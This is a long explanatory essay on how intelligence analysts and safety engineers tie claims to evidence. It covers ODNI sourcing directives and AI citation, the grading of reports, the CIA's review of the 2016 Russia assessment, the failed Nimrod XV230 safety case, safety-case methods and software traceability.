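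The new standard treats an AI tool as a source whose reliability the reader needs to judge, according to a guide for analysts by Pangea Research. Readers of a language model's summary may need to know the model's version and the prompt, while the training data, accuracy rate and confidence threshold matter more for software that spots vehicles in satellite images. ODNI adviser Chris Rasmussen said in GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence* that analysts could cite an AI system's judgements or scores together with how it reached them, but could not simply hand the work to a machine.

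These details explain how a system produced a statement, but they can't establish that it is true. If a language model summarises 50 cables, the preference for original sources still favours citing the cables. Readers may also soon be unable to check the model's output, because even with the prompt and version number they can't repeat the query once the developer has withdrawn the model.

Commercial data can cause similar problems without any AI. A company may buy records from several places, add its own estimates of where people were, and sell the result as one feed. Pangea Research explains that the citation in such cases should include who created the original data, where it is held and what the company changed.

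A separate ODNI directive, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), applies to AI systems. Where relevant, agencies must design these systems so that staff can comply with Directives 203 and 206. Agencies must also keep data traceable from input to output as far as practicable. They must tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data, unless secrecy prevents it. Staff remain accountable for any analysis that uses AI.

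### How evaluators grade a report

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the text of Directive 203, lists nine standards, the first of which is to describe sources. The others cover uncertainty, separating evidence from assumptions and judgements, alternative explanations, relevance to the reader, logical argument, changes from earlier judgements, accuracy, and visual material. Each agency must evaluate its own reports against these standards. ODNI also runs a wider programme of reviews and sends the findings to Congress. Analysts who suspect bias or political pressure can take their concerns to an ombuds.

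The evaluators' scale is not public, but Tim van Gelder, a researcher who has studied it, has described it. It is 26 pages long, and most standards have four grades, from poor (0) to excellent (3). Two evaluators assess each report and agree on the grades, and a third checks their work.

Van Gelder's research group in Melbourne tested whether people using this scale agreed with one another. The group recruited 15 people with postgraduate training, mostly in the humanities, and experience of marking essays. After two hours of training and practice, each spent four days scoring the same 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. The raters used eight of the nine standards, leaving out the one on changes from earlier judgements because the problems had no earlier reports.

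The researchers measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the reports rather than between the people rating them.

| Number of raters averaged | Reliability | Usual description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | Poor |
| 2 | 0.50 | Fair |
| 3 | 0.61 | Good, just |
| 15 | 0.90 | Excellent |

Nearly two-thirds of the variation in a single rater's scores therefore had more to do with the rater than with the report. Larger groups did better mainly because individual quirks cancel out in an average. If one rater has a reliability of *r*, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average score from *k* independent raters as *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With the single-rater figure of 0.366, the formula gives 0.63 for three raters and 0.90 for 15, close to what the researchers found.

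ODNI also uses three people, but two of them discuss the report before settling on a grade. Discussion may correct mistakes or lead both evaluators to make the same one, so the figure for three independent raters may not apply. Professional evaluators have more experience than the Melbourne raters, but they face harder reports. Van Gelder says the results justify cautious optimism, but that outsiders don't know how reliable the grading is in practice.

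The standard for visual material caused much of the disagreement between raters. When the researchers dropped its scores, the reliability of three raters rose from 0.61 to 0.76, almost as much as doubling the number of raters would have raised it. The standard made little sense for these reports, and its effect shows that adding a criterion can make an overall grade less informative.

The raters complained that the scale rewarded box-ticking. A report could earn marks for putting its assumptions under a separate heading, even if it handled them badly. Some raters found that a report could do well without answering its assigned question, provided its main message was clear. They also had to mark down an analyst who explained a probability wrongly, so one who gave no explanation could score higher.

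Adding up the grades would also let a report with poor logic score well, though Van Gelder doesn't know whether ODNI adds them up. Eight of the standards have numerical grades, with a maximum total of 24, so a report with top marks on seven and zero for logic would score 21, or 88%. Van Gelder discusses an alternative rule under which a report cannot count as excellent unless its logic is excellent.

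Grading also takes a lot of time if evaluators do it properly. To judge whether an analyst has considered the right alternatives, an evaluator has to work out what those alternatives are, which can be as hard as writing the report. Van Gelder suggests that evaluators could often save time by starting from full marks and looking for specific flaws, especially if they only need to know whether a report needs more work.

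### Do better scores mean more accurate judgements?

The eighth standard in Directive 203 is accuracy, but evaluators grade how clearly and firmly an analyst commits to a judgement, not whether it proved correct. The levels are "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned". The 2002 estimate's unqualified statement that Iraq had biological weapons could therefore have received the top grade, even though it was wrong.

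*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, 2018) identifies three assumptions behind Directive 203: that evaluators can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgements. The Melbourne experiment tested the first. Van Gelder reports some evidence on the second. Grades on the scale broadly matched the opinions of his own team, who judged the reports by a different method. This agreement is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't establish that either method captures good reasoning.

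Nobody seems to have published a test of the third assumption that compares the grades of real intelligence reports with what later happened. Directive 203 makes such a test possible because it assigns numerical ranges to probability words. "Likely" means 55–80%, for example, and "very likely" means 80–95%. An agency could count how many of the events its analysts called "likely" occurred, much as researchers scored the volunteers in the forecasting tournament, and then check whether reports with better sourcing grades had better forecasts.

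Even that would leave some doubt about whether the standards caused any improvement, as with the hyperlinks in the tournament. Later events will also never settle some judgements, such as exactly what a foreign leader hoped for in 2016. For now, the case that the standards improve accuracy rests mostly on reasoning that they should, with little direct evidence.

The evidence that the standards improve the grades isn't strong either. Bishop, who works at the intelligence agencies' own university, writes that the standards have steadily improved rigour over time, as measured by ODNI and agency evaluators. The endnote for this claim cites only a 2011 article by Richard Immerman, a historian who had earlier run the ODNI office responsible for the grading. That article can't show what happened over the following 13 years. It exists and is on the right subject, but the claim appears to go further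 than it can support.

### Critics and the case for a higher floor

Some of the best-known critics of the standards have worked in US intelligence. John Gentry, a former CIA analyst, and Mark Lowenthal, once a senior CIA official, have argued that the standards add little to what good analysts were already doing. Lowenthal and Josh Kerbel, another veteran of the agencies, also object that the standards are too basic to improve analysis much. Bishop reports that they see grading finished reports as part of an outdated idea of analysis as a production line. Kerbel has also argued that small improvements will not be enough for an increasingly complex world.

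A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief warned that attention to form could turn the standards into a performance with little connection to the agencies' mission. It compared the endnote rules to *The Chicago Manual of Style*, a detailed guide for publishers, and pointed out that the directives offer much less guidance on digital and visual material. A polished map can make weak intelligence look certain. The article did call for stricter sourcing when analysts use AI, with a record of what data the system used, how they prompted it and why they chose it.

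In a modest defence of the standards, Bishop writes that many critics accept that they are better than what came before and that they raise "the collective floor, if not the shared ceiling". His endnotes for this passage cite Lowenthal and Gentry, so the disagreement is partly about whether raising the minimum quality of analysis is enough.

I find no conflict here between the critics' first point and Bishop's defence.

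Good analysts may well have described their sources carefully before 2007, but the Iraq estimate showed that agencies could skip this when it mattered most. A written rule gives junior analysts something to cite when a manager wants stronger wording. The best evidence that the rule has raised minimum standards would be a fall in the number of very weak reports, which a rising average grade can't establish.

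Some ways of using the standards may also take less effort than grading. Bishop describes editors at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and images, who labelled each of their edits with the standard it served. They thought analysts might accept such edits more readily and would get the advice while they could still change the report.

### One judgement about the 2016 election

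In December 2016, President Obama asked for an assessment of Russian interference in the election that Donald Trump had just won. One of its judgements was that Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, "aspired" to help Trump win. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence in this judgement, while the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had moderate confidence.

In May 2025 John Ratcliffe, Trump's appointee as CIA director, ordered a review of the assessment. The agency's own analysts completed the *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* in June. They found much of the assessment's work robust. The assessment cited 173 intelligence reports and 74 open sources, and the reviewers judged it more rigorous than most in describing its sources, gaps and confidence levels. They mainly criticised the "aspired" judgement.

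That judgement relied heavily on one highly classified CIA report, so the reviewers went back to the raw intelligence behind it. An important clause was ambiguous, and a senior operations officer remarked that "five people read it five ways". The reviewers found that the report had represented the clause accurately and that the assessment had used the reading that best fitted the raw intelligence. They did not dispute the report's quality or credibility, but they thought the assessment should have been clearer about how uncertain the report's account of Putin's intentions was.

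The link was therefore sound and would have passed a spot check, but the reviewers questioned the confidence level. The assessment's annex explained that high confidence generally meant good information from multiple sources, yet the assessment emphasised only one. The rest of the case was an inference from Russian officials' public behaviour, state media, and the logic that harming one candidate in a two-person race helps the other. The reviewers called this reasoning plausible and sensible, but thought the NSA's moderate confidence fitted the evidence better.

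In Toulmin's terms, the reviewers were challenging the qualifier, which is the stated level of confidence. They could lower it without rejecting the conclusion, because a conclusion can be true even when there is too little evidence for high confidence in it.

An early draft had hidden the problem by combining three claims about Russia's goals in one finding. Several good sources supported the first two, that Putin wanted to undermine faith in American democracy and to damage Hillary Clinton, and everyone at the main drafting meeting was comfortable with high confidence in them. The thin support for the third became obvious only when NSA staff and others objected and the authors separated it from the rest. Examining claims one at a time, as outside reviewers have since done with AI developers' risk reports, makes it harder for a weak claim to gain credibility from stronger ones.

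The reviewers also found that the authors had left out evidence. The authors cited part of one credible report in support of the first two goals but omitted a part that conflicted with the third. They did not cite other credible reports that suggested Putin cared less about who won, and checking the endnotes would not have revealed those reports. The authors may have had good reasons to find the evidence they cited stronger, but readers could not see that they had weighed the evidence they omitted.

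The Steele dossier was a collection of unverified allegations about Trump and Russia by a former British intelligence officer. CIA managers strongly opposed using it, but FBI leaders insisted. The agency heads compromised by putting a summary in an annex, with a disclaimer that the dossier had not informed the conclusions. Yet the main text referred to this annex in the fourth bullet point supporting the "aspired" judgement. That reference blurred the distinction Directive 206 draws between background material and evidence.

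### What a rushed review checks

The CIA's authors had less than a week to write the assessment and less than two days to agree on it with colleagues in other agencies. Most of those colleagues first saw the draft and the most sensitive reporting at or just before a single meeting on 19 December. The CIA had obtained the key report in July but tightly restricted who could read it. Endnotes were little use to reviewers who had no time to study the sources. Some analysts and managers were never cleared to see the most contentious parts.

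The final checks took a few days in a holiday week, with staff carrying paper copies between buildings. The reviewers concluded that, under these conditions, the checks probably focused on precise wording and sourcing rather than slower, more substantial edits that might have improved the argument. One of the lead authors was surprised by how few changes came back.

This is plausibly what happens to any evidence rule under pressure. Checking that a sentence matches its source takes minutes, but asking whether one report justifies high confidence, or what else could explain it, takes longer and may start an argument with a senior colleague. In this case, pressure also came from the top. Shortly before the meeting, John Brennan, then the CIA's director, told staff that the agency heads already strongly agreed about Russia's intentions. The drafters consistently said they had not felt pushed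 towards particular conclusions, but the reviewers thought Brennan's message risked discouraging debate.

The two CIA leaders responsible for Russia had recommended removing the "aspired" judgement. They told Brennan that it had weak support and that the assessment didn't need it. The evidence trail let them identify the problem before publication, but they lacked the authority to fix it.

### The argument over the review

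Ratcliffe presented the review as proof that Brennan and other officials had "manipulated intelligence" to harm Trump. In *Retconning 'Russiagate'*, DiResta (2025) replied that the reviewers had criticised the process without disputing the conclusion. DiResta has a stake in the dispute because she led one of the teams that analysed Russian social media activity for the Senate, but the text of the review supports her reading.

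DiResta also points to evidence that emerged after the assessment. Investigators found that Russian trolls had promoted Trump and attacked Clinton, and that Russian military intelligence had stolen and leaked Democratic emails. This evidence makes the "aspired" judgement more credible now, but it can't justify the CIA's and FBI's confidence in 2016, because they didn't have most of it then.

The reviewers suggested that the rush to publish the assessment before Obama left office could look political. Their review could look political too, because they worked for a director whom Trump had appointed, on a judgement that Trump resented, and finished in under two months without consulting other agencies. That doesn't make their findings wrong, and several of them count against Ratcliffe's account. But the Senate Intelligence Committee, which had a Republican majority, had examined the same assessment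 in 2020 and found no significant problems with its tradecraft. As in the Melbourne experiment, different people applied similar standards to one document and reached different verdicts.

That flexibility matters because somebody has to choose which reports to re-examine. In February 2026, the CIA retracted or revised 19 older reports after a presidential advisory board reviewed hundreds. The agency published redacted versions of three, on subjects including contraception shortages and LGBTQ issues in the Middle East. In The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, a former senior intelligence officer who read all three found clear judgements, cited evidence and no policy advocacy. If that is right, analysts may conclude that good sourcing won't protect a report on an unwelcome subject.

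The directives have changed little. Amendments to Directive 203 have made the ombuds more independent and required annual training for analysts. The director approved the standards again in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*, an official summary. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, a list on an archived website, still includes Directives 203 and 206, with a notice that all such policies are under review for compliance with "Executive direction".

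Officials can also avoid the rules without changing them. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026), who has worked at the CIA and in the White House under both Biden and Trump, describes firings and withdrawn security clearances that have taught intelligence staff to keep quiet. Curlee also reports that in July 2026 the White House declassified selected raw reports to support claims about election interference that the agencies' finished analysis did not back. Directive 206 applies to finished analysis, so officials can release a raw report without summarizing the other evidence or saying which sources disagree.

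## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case whose evidence did not support it

American intelligence analysts have to explain how a source supports a judgement only when the source's relevance is unclear, but engineers in several dangerous industries must always explain how their evidence supports their claims. They do this in a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe. British nuclear inspectors look for arguments that link safety claims to evidence, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022). They also expect operators to use the safety case, which sets the limits within which staff may run a plant and lists the inspections needed to keep it safe.

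### How the duty arose

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Maintenance workers had removed a safety valve from a pump and covered the opening with a temporary plate. The night shift, unaware of this, started the pump, and gas escaped. Separate written permits covered the work on the valve and the work on the pump, and neither referred to the other.

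Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990. Until then, offshore operators mostly had to follow detailed rules, and government inspectors checked that they did. Cullen recommended that each operator identify the major hazards on its own platform, show how it controlled them, and submit the argument to the regulator. This became law in 1992. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* traces the first British safety cases to earlier regulations, made in 1984, on major industrial hazards. Railways and other industries also adopted safety cases, and AI developers have recently begun to do so.

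Cullen's approach relies on operators knowing their own equipment better than any inspector and wanting to find out what is wrong with it.

### One argument in two notations

Authors often draw the argument as a diagram in one of two notations. Claims-Arguments-Evidence is named after its three elements. Goal Structuring Notation, developed at the University of York, uses "goal" for a claim, "strategy" for an argument and "solution" for a piece of evidence, and adds a symbol for context.

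Suppose an imaginary aircraft has a bay where a hot air pipe runs close to a fuel pipe. Its engineers might argue as follows.

| What the engineers write | Claims-Arguments-Evidence | Goal Structuring Notation |
|---|---|---|
| The risk of a fuel fire in the bay is acceptably low | Main claim | Goal 1 |
| This includes flights with air-to-air refuelling | Part of the claim | Context |
| A fire needs fuel and a hot surface, so keeping either out of the bay prevents one | Argument | Strategy |
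| Fuel does not get into the bay | Subclaim | Goal 2 |
| Ground crews found no leaks in 500 inspections | Evidence | Solution |
| Insulation keeps every exposed surface too cool to ignite fuel | Subclaim | Goal 3 |
| Temperature readings from test flights | Evidence | Solution |

In Goal Structuring Notation, goals are rectangles, strategies are parallelograms and solutions are circles. Arrows run from each goal down to whatever supports it. A small diamond under a goal means nobody has supported it yet, which makes unfinished work easy to see.

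The diagram can look complete when the argument is not, because Goal Structuring Notation lets authors connect a solution directly to a goal without writing down a warrant. The engineers could therefore link the 500 inspections to Goal 2 without stating the warrant that an inspection on the ground would reveal a leak that happens during refuelling in the air. If it wouldn't, the inspections are weak evidence about flights that refuel in the air, which matter most.

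### What happened to XV230

On 2 September 2006 RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The crew couldn't reach the fire, and the bay where it started had no extinguishing system.

The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. Its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot air duct. Designers had created the danger in stages, fitting the first duct in about 1969, extending the hot air system in about 1979, and adding permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989.

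The Nimrod already had a safety case. BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturers, carried out the first two phases of the work, and the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to passages of the review quoted in Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*.

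Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He concluded that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. His conclusion is fairly convincing because the safety case had listed the fatal hazard, as number H73, though any claim about what would have happened is uncertain.

### Why nobody dealt with hazard H73

BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004 with 40% of the hazards left "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73 was in both groups. Many of the open entries carried only a vague recommendation for further work. BAE Systems gave the impression at the handover meetings that it had finished the task, and Haddon-Cave found that the company had deliberately not disclosed how much work remained.

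The ministry's team and QinetiQ should have caught this. The ministry's team put a relatively junior person in charge of the project and signed off the work without reading the BAE Systems reports carefully. QinetiQ sent someone poorly briefed to the crucial meeting and later signed off without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

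Even a small spot check would probably have exposed the problem. With 40% of the hazards open, a person who looked up five at random had about a 92% chance of finding at least one that was open. The check required no engineering expertise, since the word "Open" was in the report.

The ministry's team then had to rate the outstanding hazards itself. It rated H73 "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave said it plainly was not. Such ratings usually combine an accident's severity with its likelihood, so underestimating the likelihood can make even a catastrophic hazard look acceptable. George Baber, who had led the team, told the inquest that the team had graded an explosion in the bay as "improbable". Army Technology reported that he said a higher grade would have required further action.

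The safety case therefore depended on the claim "Improbable", and the ministry had little basis for it. Nobody was monitoring trends in fuel leaks or analysing past failures of the ducts, according to the review's chapter on organisational causes, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*. In November 2004, a hot air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The safety case was still four months from completion, but nobody considered what the rupture meant for it, according to Human Factors 101.

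### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave thought the safety case was undermined by a widespread assumption among the people involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. If that was true, they had nothing they needed to learn from the safety case, and it made sense to finish it with as little effort as possible.

The Nimrod's long record of safe flying was weaker evidence than it looked. The permanent refuelling equipment was only about 12 years old when work on the safety case began, and the RAF had started using the aircraft more heavily in the late 1990s. Much of the record therefore came from Nimrods with different equipment, doing different work. The aircraft were also ageing. Evidence that had once supported a claim about the fleet was now partly out of date.

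The assumption also shaped how the authors worked. They dug out old design documents to show that the aircraft met its original requirements, which Haddon-Cave described as archaeology, and did much less to find out what could go wrong with it now. The review observed that an analysis of past incidents could have found the Challenger space shuttle or the Piper Alpha oil platform safe the day before each disaster.

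The people most likely to challenge the assumption were those who flew or maintained the aircraft at its base, RAF Kinloss. According to Haddon-Cave, none of them helped to write the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

### A warning dismissed for lack of evidence

In 1998 a review team warned the ministry about falling staff numbers, declining experience and the strain of keeping old Nimrods flying. These concerns were dismissed as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus" in the notes of a meeting about the team's report. When Haddon-Cave visited RAF Kinloss ten years later, staff told him many of the same things.

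The ministry required crews to prove that the fleet was in danger but let officials assume it was safe. Any organisation that demands evidence can make this mistake, particularly when the people who are worried have no time or authority to collect data. A fairer rule would have required the ministry to investigate the warning or record its reasons for rejecting it.

The ministry's logistics organisation had to cut its output costs by 20% in five years. Baber's team had to save money, support aircraft in two wars and keep the Nimrod flying past its planned retirement because its replacement was late. Baber said he sometimes felt "abandoned" after the ministry removed a level of senior oversight above him. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* accepts that these pressures partly explain why Baber and a colleague neglected the safety case, but does not excuse them.

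### What was wrong with safety cases in general

Haddon-Cave concluded that the Nimrod safety case was an extreme example of common problems. Military safety cases were far too long, partly because a thick report helped consultants justify their invoices, which he called the "thud factor". The safety cases also gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, so a reader could not easily tell which mattered.

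Much of the length came from outsourcing. Safety cases were written by consultants who might never have seen the aircraft, and at some firms secretaries had prepared them. The customer wanted a document that complied with the regulations and concluded that the aircraft was safe, and usually got one. Auditors then checked whether everyone had followed the procedure, but few asked whether the argument was any good.

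Cullen had heard similar complaints when he investigated the fatal 1999 train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. One witness, a former railway inspector, said that audits tended to "chase paper trails" when they should have been checking what happened on the ground. The problem therefore also existed outside the armed forces, and Cullen's inquiry had described it while BAE Systems was still working on the Nimrod.

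In his speech, Haddon-Cave also warned against being dazzled by diagrams, having seen some that were yards long. He recommended an article by Tim Kelly, a leading developer of Goal Structuring Notation, who had listed traps such as the "apologetic safety case", in which authors explain away a fault because redesign would cost too much. Another trap is to claim that engineers have acceptably dealt with every identified hazard and just refer the reader to the hazard log, which in the Nimrod's case contained H73.

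### Haddon-Cave's remedies

Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when properly used. He proposed that the ministry write them itself, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. Each type of aircraft would have one concise case covering its whole life, backed by a single register of risks. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", to remind authors that their job was to manage risk and not to assume safety.

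The ministry accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, according to *Nimrod Review* (2009), his statement welcoming its response. The accepted recommendations included a new approach to safety cases and an independent airworthiness authority. *MASSC*, a manual from the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), still calls the documents safety cases rather than using the new name, and one chapter uses the Nimrod to warn of common pitfalls. The nuclear regulator's guide also has an appendix on the lessons from the Nimrod.

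Shorter documents written by people who know the aircraft should be easier to check and harder to ignore. But staff who know a system well may also be the most convinced that it is safe, and it was the ministry's own team that rated H73 "Tolerable".

### The confirmation-bias objection

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, a 2011 working paper catalogued as Leveson (2016), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues that the problem lies in the task itself. Because of confirmation bias, people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to read ambiguous results in its favour. She proposes that engineers instead look for ways the system could cause harm.

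The objection fits Lerner and Tetlock's finding that people who are held accountable after committing themselves to a judgement look for arguments to defend it. A team usually writes a safety case for a system that its employer has already built and wants to use. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) went further than Leveson, writing that research had shown it was extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

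The Nimrod case supports the objection only in part. The "Tolerable" rating and the belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" look very much like confirmation bias. But biased authors would presumably have closed the open hazards with weak arguments. BAE Systems left them open and dishonestly hid how many there were. The ministry and QinetiQ lacked diligence, accepting reports they had not properly read. So telling all three to search for danger might not have helped much.

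Some practitioners doubt that safety cases create any special bias. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a message to a system safety mailing list, a specialist said that some companies present the same case for the same equipment both to regulators who require safety cases and to civil aviation authorities, which certify it under different rules. The specialist saw no systematic difference in how assessors worked, but did criticise one standard's weak requirements for treating old software as "proven in use", an argument much like the one about the Nimrod's 30 years of flying.

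### Recording reasons for doubt

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, specialists in system safety, accept that bias is a danger and have redesigned the safety case to counter it. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020) they ask people writing a safety case to search for "defeaters", or reasons the argument might be wrong, and to record each one and the response to it. The writers can also produce a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe.

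A defeater can cast doubt on either a claim or a step in the reasoning. The engineers of the imaginary aircraft claimed that its insulation keeps every surface too cool to ignite fuel. A test flight on which the pipe overheated would contradict that claim. Someone could also accept the temperature readings but point out that a spark from damaged wiring can ignite fuel without any hot surface. This objection casts doubt on the strategy, which relied on hot surfaces being the only source of ignition.

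Bloomfield and Rushby also want each step to be deductive where possible, so that the main claim must be true if the subclaims are. They offer five standard patterns of argument for this, each with conditions the author has to meet. For example, an author who splits a claim into parts has to show that the parts cover the whole. Under that rule, the Nimrod engineers would have had to list every source of ignition, and would probably have thought of the wiring.

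Evidence itself rarely proves anything with certainty, so Bloomfield and Rushby propose measuring how strongly it supports a claim. One common way is to compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false:

odds after seeing the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability if it is false)

This shows why a long safe record can mislead. Imagine that a hidden flaw would destroy one aircraft in a fleet every 40 years on average. The fleet would still have about a 47% chance of flying for 30 years without such a loss. A fleet without the flaw would certainly have a clean record, so the record makes its absence only about twice as likely relative to its presence. Someone who began at 50% should end at about 68%, which is far too low to justify skipping the analysis. (These numbers are invented,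 and the real rate for the Nimrod is unknown.)

In later work, Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single number can express confidence in a safety case. They look separately at the positive argument, the objections to it, and the doubts that remain, according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), which describes software for checking the logic of such cases. Readers of a case can then see which problems its authors have accepted and which they think they have solved.

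Leaving out inconvenient evidence, the weakness that the CIA's reviewers found in the 2016 election assessment, is harder when authors record their doubts. But authors who believe a system is safe may record only objections they can easily answer. Somebody else needs to look for the difficult ones, and Kelly's list of traps includes a lack of people with the skills to do so. QinetiQ was supposed to be independent, but its independence achieved very little because it lacked the time, briefing and willingness to read the reports.

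### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

The evidence is thin on both sides. A 2017 review for NASA by Rinehart and colleagues collected the benefits that the many supporters of safety cases claim. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins weigh these claims against the objections. They reject some criticisms as mistaken, including the idea that engineers always write safety cases at the end of a project, but think that confirmation bias deserves serious attention. They note that one could also ask for proof that other safety activities work.

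In a review of Leveson's paper on the US Chemical Safety Board's website, Wilkinson says that published North Sea data do not support one of her claims about the offshore industry. Wilkinson also objects that she gave too much attention to the Nimrod, a single well-known failure. Both points seem fair. But a better offshore safety record would not show what safety cases had contributed, because Cullen made 106 recommendations after Piper Alpha and operators changed their equipment, training and permit systems in the same years.

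Major accidents are also too rare to show quickly whether safety cases work. Suppose safety cases halved the rate of disasters in an industry, from one every 20 years to one every 40. The chance of going 20 years without a disaster would rise from about 37% to 61%. A regulator who saw no disasters in 20 years could not tell whether the safety cases had worked or the industry had been lucky.

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) cites a criticism by Steinzor that the value of safety cases depends on the regulatory culture around them. If so, good results in Britain would not guarantee good results in a country where regulators have fewer experts or a more hostile relationship with industry.

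Researchers have looked more closely at the narrower question of whether anyone can calculate how much confidence a safety case deserves. NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined the proposed methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They knew of little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results in practice. The methods' inventors usually offered one example with a plausible answer, rather than running an experiment or checking the method against past cases.

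Bloomfield and Rushby expect their method to avoid these problems. But *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports that they say the method's probabilities mean little in themselves and are useful only for comparisons. That limit seems sensible. An engineer could use the figures to see which of two designs has the stronger argument, or which missing evidence would help most, but should not use them to tell a minister that an aircraft is 99.9% certain to be safe.

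Researchers could test the main disagreement between Leveson and her critics without waiting for disasters. They could plant known faults in a set of designs, ask some teams to write safety cases and others to search for hazards as Leveson recommends, and count the faults each group finds. The experiment would not measure accidents.

### What safety cases cost

Cost estimates are patchy as well. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid warned in *Safety Case Development* that safety cases were becoming larger and more expensive as systems grew more complex and certification standards stricter. A nuclear operator may need a new or substantially revised safety case for each stage from design to decommissioning. The cost is still debated in Britain, where the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) includes a chapter on risk management and proportionality.

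Besides the fees, writing and reviewing documents leaves staff less time for inspection and repair, which is hardest to justify when nobody reads the documents. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "paperwork culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it safe.

After the accident, the ministry commissioned a second safety case for the Nimrod. According to Human Factors 101, the consultancy fees alone came to more than £3 million, roughly seven times the cost of the first safety case.

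## Safety-critical software: tracing requirements to code and tests

A safety case for a modern car or aircraft must include evidence about its software, which may run to millions of lines. Engineers organise much of this evidence through traceability, which means recording links between requirements, design, code and tests so that anyone can start from one and find the others. The links are far more numerous than those in the Nimrod safety case and also smaller, since one might connect a single sentence to a single file.

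### Following one requirement

Suppose an imaginary electric car must not drive away while it is charging. Its engineers might record the following chain.

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Requirement R12 | The motor must stay off while a charging cable is connected |
| Design element D7 | The motor controller reads the socket's cable sensor before it supplies power |
| Code | The function "allow_drive" in the motor controller's software |
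| Test T31 | Plug in a cable, press the accelerator and measure the power reaching the motor |
| Test result | Passed on software version 4.2 |

The company then adds a second charging socket at the back of the car, and an engineer changes R12 to cover both sockets. The engineer follows the links from R12 to D7, which mentions only one sensor, and then to the function and the test, and marks all three as suspect until somebody has checked them. T31 needs a second part that uses the rear socket, and its old result no longer counts because it came from software written before the rear socket was added. Without the links, the engineer might forget T31, which would still pass because it only tries the front socket.

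Engineers can also follow the links from code back to requirements. If "allow_drive" also keeps the car still while a door is open, changing it could break that behaviour, so the engineer uses the links to find which other requirements to test again.

The links still don't show that the evidence supports the claim. T31 is good evidence that the motor stays off while the car is charging. Somebody might also cite it for the broader claim that the car can't move while charging, but it doesn't support that claim, because a car parked on a slope can roll with its motor off.

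### What the standards require

*Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (Rempel, 2016) notes that several safety standards explicitly require traceability. They include DO-178C, for civil aircraft software, and ISO 26262, for road vehicles.

DO-178C calls for links that can be followed in both directions. One chain runs from the requirements for an aircraft system to the software's high-level requirements, then to more detailed requirements and the source code. Another runs from the requirements to test cases, test procedures and results. Developers of less critical software can leave out some of these links. Engineers also measure which parts of the code their tests run. If no test runs a piece of code, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may be unnecessary.

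ISO 26262 requires developers to link each safety requirement to its source, to the more detailed requirements or design that implements it, and to the checks that verify it.

Under either standard, an auditor with decent software can list every requirement without a test in minutes.

### Experiments with and without links

For decades, engineers had to follow these rules with hardly any evidence that links helped them. Mäder and Egyed (2015), in *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability when evolving and maintaining a software system?*, reported a controlled experiment with 71 people. The participants worked on real maintenance tasks from two programs written by other people: GanttProject, which draws up project schedules, and iTrust, a medical records system. They had links for only half of the tasks. They sketched their solutions on paper so that differences in programming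 skill would matter less.

People with links worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions (for example, about 60 right in every 100 tasks instead of 40). Together, the two averages imply nearly twice as many correct solutions per hour. itemis, which sells traceability software, reports that all but two participants felt the links had helped them.

These large effects come from an experiment, so they are much better evidence than testimonials. But the participants were new to the code. Someone who has worked on a program for years already knows where most things are and would probably gain less. The participants also received correct links, so they didn't have to create them or discover halfway through a task that one was wrong.

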